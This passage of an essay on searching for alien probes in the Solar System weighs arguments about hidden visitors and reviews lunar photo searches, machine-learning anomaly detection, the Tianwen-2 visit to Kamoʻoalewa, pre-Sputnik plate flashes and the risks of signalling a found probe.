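In 1983, Sagan and William Newman raised a separate objection to Tipler's machines, arguing that self-copying probes would be too dangerous to build because nobody could be sure of controlling them. *The prospect of von neumann probes* (2022) describes one proposed safeguard, a counter that makes a probe's memory degrade after a set number of copies, much as cells stop dividing. Probes with this limit could still reach us. On Freitas's figures, if each probe makes ten copies, eleven generations produce 100 billion probes, about one for every star in the galaxy.

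### The trouble with many visitors

Hart's most general objection was that any explanation based on aliens' choices must hold for every species at all times. Even if most civilizations prefer to stay hidden, the exceptions will be noticed. The objection gets stronger as the number of visitors grows. If each visitor has a 90% chance of leaving nothing that we would have noticed by now, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is 35% for ten visitors and about one in 40,000 for a hundred. With the 10,000 visits that Sagan estimated, even a 99.99% chance for each would leave only slightly more than a one-in-three chance that all went unnoticed.

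Crawford takes this objection seriously. He thinks that civilizations either have been very rare or are deliberately hiding from us (the zoo hypothesis). He doubts the zoo hypothesis because many independent civilizations would be unlikely to follow the same rules, so he leans towards rarity.

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu reply that a probe a few meters across could go unnoticed without any policy of concealment, because nobody has searched the Solar System. This removes the need for a galaxy-wide agreement to hide, but it doesn't explain the absence of settlers or of visitors who wanted our attention. The lurker answer therefore works best if there have been few visitors, as in Clarke's story.

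Zuckerman (2026), in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*, argues that no alien probes have come here, since we know of none. He calculates that about 2 million old, single, Sun-like stars have passed within 100 light years of us in the past 2 billion years. He thinks any curious civilization around one of them would have seen that Earth had life and sent a probe to orbit it. From the absence of such probes, he concludes that the galaxy has at most about 10,000 communicative civilizations.

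But Zuckerman takes the fact that no probe has been found to mean that none exists, which is the step that Freitas disputed. The limit is also looser than it sounds, because it is the number at which we should expect one visiting civilization on average, and that still leaves a 37% chance of none.

A newer proposal, *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), accepts that old civilizations should have sent machines here. It argues that a civilization must first survive long enough to build a space industry run by artificial intelligence, and may then spread in a form that is hard to see. There would then be fewer visitors, and they might be harder to notice. Both effects would support the lurker answer, but it would still have to hold for every civilization, as Hart required.

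### What different makers would leave

Our failure to notice a probe is weakest as evidence against one sent to study us. Freitas thought such a probe might observe without making contact or trying to hide, and that its makers would choose a site for efficiency and safety. We would therefore not see it until we looked in the right place.

A probe of the kind Bracewell proposed should have answered by now. People have been broadcasting for about a century, and nobody has confirmed an echo from a probe, which is fairly good evidence that no working probe near Earth is trying to talk to us. Freitas suggested that a probe might instead stay silent toward a species that lives on only one planet and make finding it a test that the species must pass before contact, much like Clarke's monolith.

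An alarm should also avoid signalling Earth, but it eventually has to send a signal to its makers, which could reveal where they are. Freitas thought a cautious society could protect itself with coded messages, false trails and relays in uninhabited systems. We might therefore intercept an alarm's signal without learning anything about who was receiving it.

Ellery

*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) suggests that a self-copying probe that used lunar or asteroid material might leave an artifact in return, buried with valuable ores on the Moon for whoever later became able to dig it up. Ellery thinks the obvious choice would be a universal constructor, a machine that can build other machines, including copies of itself. This idea leads to a more specific prediction than most, which is that if the probe built nuclear reactors on the Moon, they should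 have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium.

*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes the berserker hypothesis, in which a civilization sends out probes to destroy potential rivals before they become dangerous. Ellery derives the strategy from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If two civilizations meet only once and know nothing about each other, each should strike first. This assumes that a strike is likely to succeed, since a failed one would reveal the attacker and make an enemy of the survivor.

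Berserkers would explain why the galaxy is quiet, but a working one near Earth should have detected our radio signals. Our survival suggests that there is no berserker here, or that it has broken down, is waiting for something else, or has not yet arrived. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be left to discuss the matter if a berserker had already struck.

### Whether anyone could prove it wrong

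Hart complained that nobody had proposed a scientific test of the zoo hypothesis. In response, Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu distinguish two cases. If aliens are determined to hide and have far better technology than ours, no search can rule them out, so the idea is untestable. But if their probes are merely small and far apart, each search makes their presence more or less likely. Freitas likewise set aside perfect concealment as a trivial explanation.

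Benford argues that the search for lurkers is falsifiable if people say exactly what they are looking for. A spacecraft could check, for example, whether a particular asteroid has any artificial object larger than a meter on its surface. That is right for each asteroid, but people who think there is a probe somewhere can always say that it is smaller, buried deeper or in a more distant orbit. By the formula, searching 90% of the Moon's surface and finding nothing would lower a starting probability of 0.1 to 0.011. If somebody then says that the probe was as likely to be underground as on the surface, the search has covered only 45% of the hiding places, and the probability goes back up to 0.058. This change is reasonable if burial was always a possibility, but if people add new hiding places only after each failed search, no result can count against their claim.

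Crawford describes a test that might work even if aliens hid their probes carefully. Any civilization that works in space produces debris, and starlight would push the smallest specks out of its planetary system. Some would drift into ours and settle in the Moon's regolith, its surface layer of dust and broken rock. Aliens who kept their probes away from us might still be unable to stop specks a thousandth of a millimeter across. Finding grains of an artificial alloy from another star would show that somebody had built things in space, but not that they had ever sent a probe here. Finding none would be harder to interpret until someone can estimate how many grains to expect.

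## Where people have looked, and what they could have missed

### What the Moon does to a machine

The Moon has no weather, so how long a probe would stay visible there depends mostly on meteorites. Davies and Wagner expect dust to coat an instrument within a few hundred years, making it hard to tell from the ground around it. Impacts also churn the regolith, and over hundreds of millions of years they could bury an object a few tens of meters across, though they sometimes bring buried objects back up.

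A seismometer at the Apollo 12 landing site detected about one grapefruit-sized meteorite a month within 350 kilometers. At that rate, one lands within 6 meters of any given spot about every 300 million years. Clarke's pyramid stood in the open for some two billion years, so about seven should have landed on or right beside it, and it could not have survived without its force field.

Davies and Wagner think aliens who wanted a message to last a few million years could leave it on or near the surface, with a beacon that works through a few centimeters of regolith. To last more than about 100 million years, the message would have to be buried deep, and its beacon would have to work through several meters of ground. They suggest long-wavelength radio or a strong magnetic field.

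The monolith fits this physics better than the pyramid. It is buried, and people in *2001* find it by its magnetic field. But it is only three or four million years old, so by Davies and Wagner's estimate it could have survived near the surface. Its makers needed to bury it mainly because sunlight sets off its alarm.

### A million photographs

NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed the Moon since 2009, and in its sharpest pictures each pixel covers about half a meter. Davies and Wagner proposed searching these pictures for messages, instruments, trash and mines. They admitted that success was very unlikely, but the pictures already existed and looking through them would cost little.

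Solar panels would be relatively easy to see, because any clean enough to work would appear as large black geometric shapes. The best places for them are near the poles, where some ground is in almost constant sunlight. The orbiter has photographed the poles well, and nobody has found an obvious array there. An old open-cast mine would be harder to recognize because it might look like a crater. Davies and Wagner thought it hopeless to search for dropped tools. Lava tubes would protect equipment best, but a camera in orbit cannot see into them.

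The main obstacle was time. Davies and Wagner expected that covering the Moon would take about a million images, and that a person would need 30 to 60 minutes to check each one for something like a small lander. That comes to 500,000 to 1,000,000 hours, or 25 to 50 hours each for 20,000 volunteers. Wagner had written software that could process 200 images an hour, so the full set would take 5,000 hours, or about seven months of continuous running. But the software looked only for pits, and a person still had to check what it found.

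In 2019, Benford listed the Moon among the less promising places for a lurker, partly because "teams of people" were looking carefully at photographs of almost all of it and had seen only human equipment. In *Is ET Lurking in Our Cosmic Backyard?* (2021), he wrote that no one had inspected the vast majority of about 2 million photographs by eye. He also now considered the Moon a better prospect than the co-orbital objects he had favored. His later account of the photographs is more believable, given how many hours a search by eye would take.

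Benford added that software had already found rockfalls in 2 million of the orbiter's images, and took this as proof that a search for artifacts about a meter across was possible. But it is harder to write software that recognizes an alien machine than a rockfall, because nobody knows what the machine would look like.

### Teaching software what is normal

Lesnikowski, Bickel and Angerhausen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Anomalous Features in Ultra-Large Planetary Remote Sensing Datasets*, tried to get around this problem by training a neural network to compress small squares of the lunar surface and then redraw them. After training on 52 million squares, the network could redraw plain ground well but did worse with anything unusual. The software gives each square an anomaly score based on the size of the redrawing error and how unusual the compressed version is, so people can start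 with the highest-scoring squares.

The test objects included fresh craters, volcanic pits, three Apollo landers and Surveyor 3, an American probe 3 meters across. Lesnikowski and colleagues measured average precision, roughly the share of correct finds among the squares a person would have to check. The software scored 327 times higher than random choice for fresh craters and 239 times higher for pits, but only about seven times higher for the Apollo 16 lander and twice as high for Surveyor 3. Even with its help, a person would check about 29,000 squares for each correct sighting of Surveyor 3. An alien probe might be just as small, and small spacecraft look much like boulders at this resolution.

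Lesnikowski and colleagues estimated that one graphics processor could scan the whole collection in 173 days, and a hundred cloud processors in about two days, but they did not run the scan. Checking the results would be the slow part. Two million images contain about 130 billion squares. If the software flagged one square in a thousand and a person checked one every second, the checking would take about 36,000 hours.

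*A Machine Learning Based Search for Lunar Anomalies* (Kelahan, Angerhausen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the same software on 13 landed or crashed spacecraft, in which it did about three times better than random choice. The software also flagged two features, in the craters Plaskett and Paracelsus C, that enthusiasts had already called strange. Kelahan and colleagues identify the first as an outcrop that sheds boulders and the second as two angular boulders, probably left by an impact. A high score therefore means only that something is unusual, and the natural oddities in the tests scored higher than the spacecraft. The researchers still hope to map anomalies across the whole Moon.

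Other methods have scored higher on easier tests. Loveland and Sime, in *Anomaly Detection Methods for Finding Technosignatures*, compared four methods at four known mission sites. Sander and Wöhler, in *Lunar Technosignatures*, tested three methods at the Apollo 15 and 17 sites. The best of them found about 97% of the image patches that contained part of a lander. Of the patches it flagged, 92% at Apollo 15 and 62% at Apollo 17 did contain part of one.

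Those percentages would fall sharply in a search of the whole Moon. Sander and Wöhler tested patches close to the landers, and their results imply that about 15% of these patches showed part of a lander. The results also imply that the method wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the empty patches at Apollo 15 and 10% at Apollo 17. A full image holds about 5,000 patches of that size, so at those rates the method would produce between 80 and 500 false alarms per image, even if there was nothing to find.

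The hunt for Luna 9, which made the first soft landing on the Moon in 1966, shows how hard it is to find a small object there. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Say They May Have Found a Long-Lost Lunar Lander* describes two rival searches. Lewis Pinault of University College London and his colleagues trained software on the Apollo sites, and it picked out several candidate sites for Luna 9. Vitaly Egorov chose a different site by matching the landscape to Luna 9's own photographs. The lander is a sphere about two feet across, hardly more than one pixel in the orbital images. According to Scientific American's *Space archaeologists may have found a long-lost Soviet lander on the moon*, Egorov hoped that the Indian orbiter Chandrayaan-2, whose pixels cover a quarter of a meter, could settle the question. These searchers had photographs taken from the landing site and knew exactly what Luna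 9 looked like, but people looking for an alien probe would have neither advantage.

Complete camera coverage of the Moon therefore doesn't amount to a complete search. Fields, Gupta and Sandora (2023), in *Information Gain as a Tool for Assessing Biosignature Missions*, say the orbiter has covered the entire surface at a resolution of half a meter. They conclude that we can be more confident that the Moon has no lurkers than we can be about any other body they considered, including Earth, where the oceans hide most of the surface. But their calculation assumes that people would recognize any lurker larger than the camera's resolution, and it leaves out buried ones. Henrique, Sheikh and Fields (2026), in *Solar System Surface Technosignatures*, report that nobody has found even a candidate artifact on another body's surface, and that nobody has yet used the images to calculate a limit on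 how many artifacts there could be.

The monolith was buried, so no photograph would have shown it before people dug it up. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) recommends that future missions carry radar, which could find artifacts both on and below the surface.

### The stable points near the Moon

Freitas and the astronomer Francisco Valdes looked for probes in space instead. In 1979, they photographed the regions around two points on the Moon's orbit, 60 degrees ahead of the Moon and 60 degrees behind it. The pulls of Earth and the Moon balance at these points, so a spacecraft can stay near them with little fuel. They found nothing down to about the 14th magnitude, far too faint to see with the naked eye. In 1982, they searched more thoroughly, covering all five points of this kind, and again found no probe.

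The brightness of the full Moon gives an idea of what the first search could have detected. At the Moon's distance, a fully lit object as dark as the Moon would have to be about 16 meters across to reach 14th magnitude. A 10-meter object would have to reflect about 30% of the light that fell on it, compared with the Moon's 12%. The search could therefore have detected a large or shiny probe but not a small, dark one. Benford's statement that the two points contain only interplanetary dust is stronger than this evidence allows.

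### Kamoʻoalewa and Tianwen-2

In 2019, Benford favored the co-orbital objects as hiding places. A lurker on one could watch Earth from nearby, with solid ground to anchor it and raw materials to use. It would also get more sunlight than in the asteroid belt. Benford wrote that astronomers knew almost nothing about these objects beyond their orbits and some faint images.

Benford's first choice was Kamoʻoalewa (2016 HO3), which is between 40 and 100 meters across. Seen from Earth, it appears to loop around us, at about 38 to 100 times the Moon's distance. He suggested studying its spectrum, using radar to look for the sudden bright glints that metal surfaces produce, and sending a spacecraft.

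Co-orbital objects do not stay near Earth for long, however. Kamoʻoalewa settled into its present orbit only about a century ago. Benford noted in 2021 that a probe that landed on such an object long ago would since have drifted away with it. These objects are therefore good places to look for a recent visitor, but not for anything as old as Clarke's pyramid.

China's Tianwen-2 spacecraft is now at Kamoʻoalewa. It left Earth on May 29, 2025 and arrived in July 2026, according to David (2026), *China Asteroid Explorer Snags Samples*. It took high-resolution images and measured the asteroid's spectrum and heat, and the mission team worked out its shape, size and rotation. *China's Tianwen-2 probe conducts first asteroid sampling* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the spacecraft collected its first sample on December 5. It matched the asteroid's rotation from 30 meters up, descended,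 and gathered material with brushes and jets of gas.

The mission has not yet shown where Kamoʻoalewa came from. GeekRadar's *Tianwen-2 collects its first sample from the asteroid* (2026) describes two competing accounts, one of which is that the asteroid is a piece of the Moon, possibly from the crater Giordano Bruno. Studying the grains in laboratories on Earth could help decide between the two.

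Benford allowed that a co-orbital object might be wholly artificial. Ordinary rock in the samples, whatever its origin, would count strongly against that, but it would not rule out a machine elsewhere on the asteroid. The images are more useful for finding one. Kamoʻoalewa has less than a billionth of the Moon's surface area, so people could realistically inspect every picture of it. They could look for artificial objects large enough for the camera to resolve, but not for anything under the surface.

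### Flashes before the first satellites

The astronomer Beatriz Villarroel and her colleagues have looked for probes in photographs taken before Sputnik's launch in 1957. They use glass plates from a sky survey that began at Palomar Observatory in California in 1949. Some of the plates show starlike points that are missing from other pictures of the same part of the sky. In 2025, the team reported that some of these points lie along straight lines, as they might if a turning object in orbit had reflected sunlight several times. They also found far fewer points than expected where Earth's shadow would keep sunlight from objects in high orbit. In another paper that year, Villarroel and Stephen Bruehl reported that the points were about 45% more likely to appear within a day of a nuclear test.

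The simplest alternative is that the points are flaws in the photographic emulsion. Critics, including the astronomer Nigel Hambly, argued in 2024 that earlier examples were such flaws because they were sharper and rounder than the images of real stars. Villarroel's group replies that a flash lasting less than a second would also look sharper than a star, since the air would not have time to blur it. The group adds that flaws should not be rarer in Earth's shadow.

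The shadow is the better of these two replies, but it covers only a small part of the sky, and flaws are not spread evenly over a plate. Misjudging how many flaws to expect in the shadow could therefore produce a false shortage. The link with nuclear tests is not clear evidence of alien probes either, because the tests themselves might have caused flashes or damaged plates.

If the flashes were real, they would show that something reflective was above the atmosphere, but not how large it was or whether it is still there. The plates would also miss a dull probe, or one whose flat surfaces never reflected sunlight toward Earth during an exposure.

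### Signaling to a probe, or breaking one

Benford also wants to send signals to co-orbital objects and listen for a reply. He suggests sending a photograph of the object to tell any lurker there that we have seen it. Many people object to sending messages to other stars because a hostile society might notice us. Benford answers that a nearby lurker already knows we are here, so a signal to it adds no risk.

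That is reasonable if the lurker is working, has been observing us and has already reported home. But a machine can be close to us without its makers knowing we exist, as Wilson supposes is the case with the pyramid. Radar would probably do no harm then, because only breaking the machine alerts its makers. The danger comes later, when people drill into it to see how it works.

Other designs would make the radar message itself dangerous. A lurker might ignore our broadcasts, which are not meant for it, and report only when somebody addresses it directly. Such a machine would learn from Benford's photograph that we have found it. Freitas suggests that a probe might treat being discovered as a test, in which case the message could also affect what it does next. Benford shows that a signal would not reveal our existence to a lurker that is already watching, but not that the signal would have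 no effect.

Anyone who found a suspected probe would not know which design it had. They could begin by measuring its heat, gamma rays and radio emissions from a distance, which would also help show whether it still had power. If it was transmitting, they could avoid interrupting it, in case it was like the pyramid. If it was underground, they could keep sunlight off it while they dug, in case it was like the monolith. These precautions would take little effort, but they would not protect against a trigger nobody had thought of.

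Some published guidance exists, but its best-known rule is about signals. In its 2010 revised principles for scientists who search for extraterrestrial intelligence, the International Academy of Astronautics calls for careful checking of any evidence and asks scientists not to answer a confirmed signal before consulting a broadly representative international body, such as the United Nations. With a machine like the pyramid, that consultation would have to happen before anyone tried to open it, because breaking it would already be an answer.
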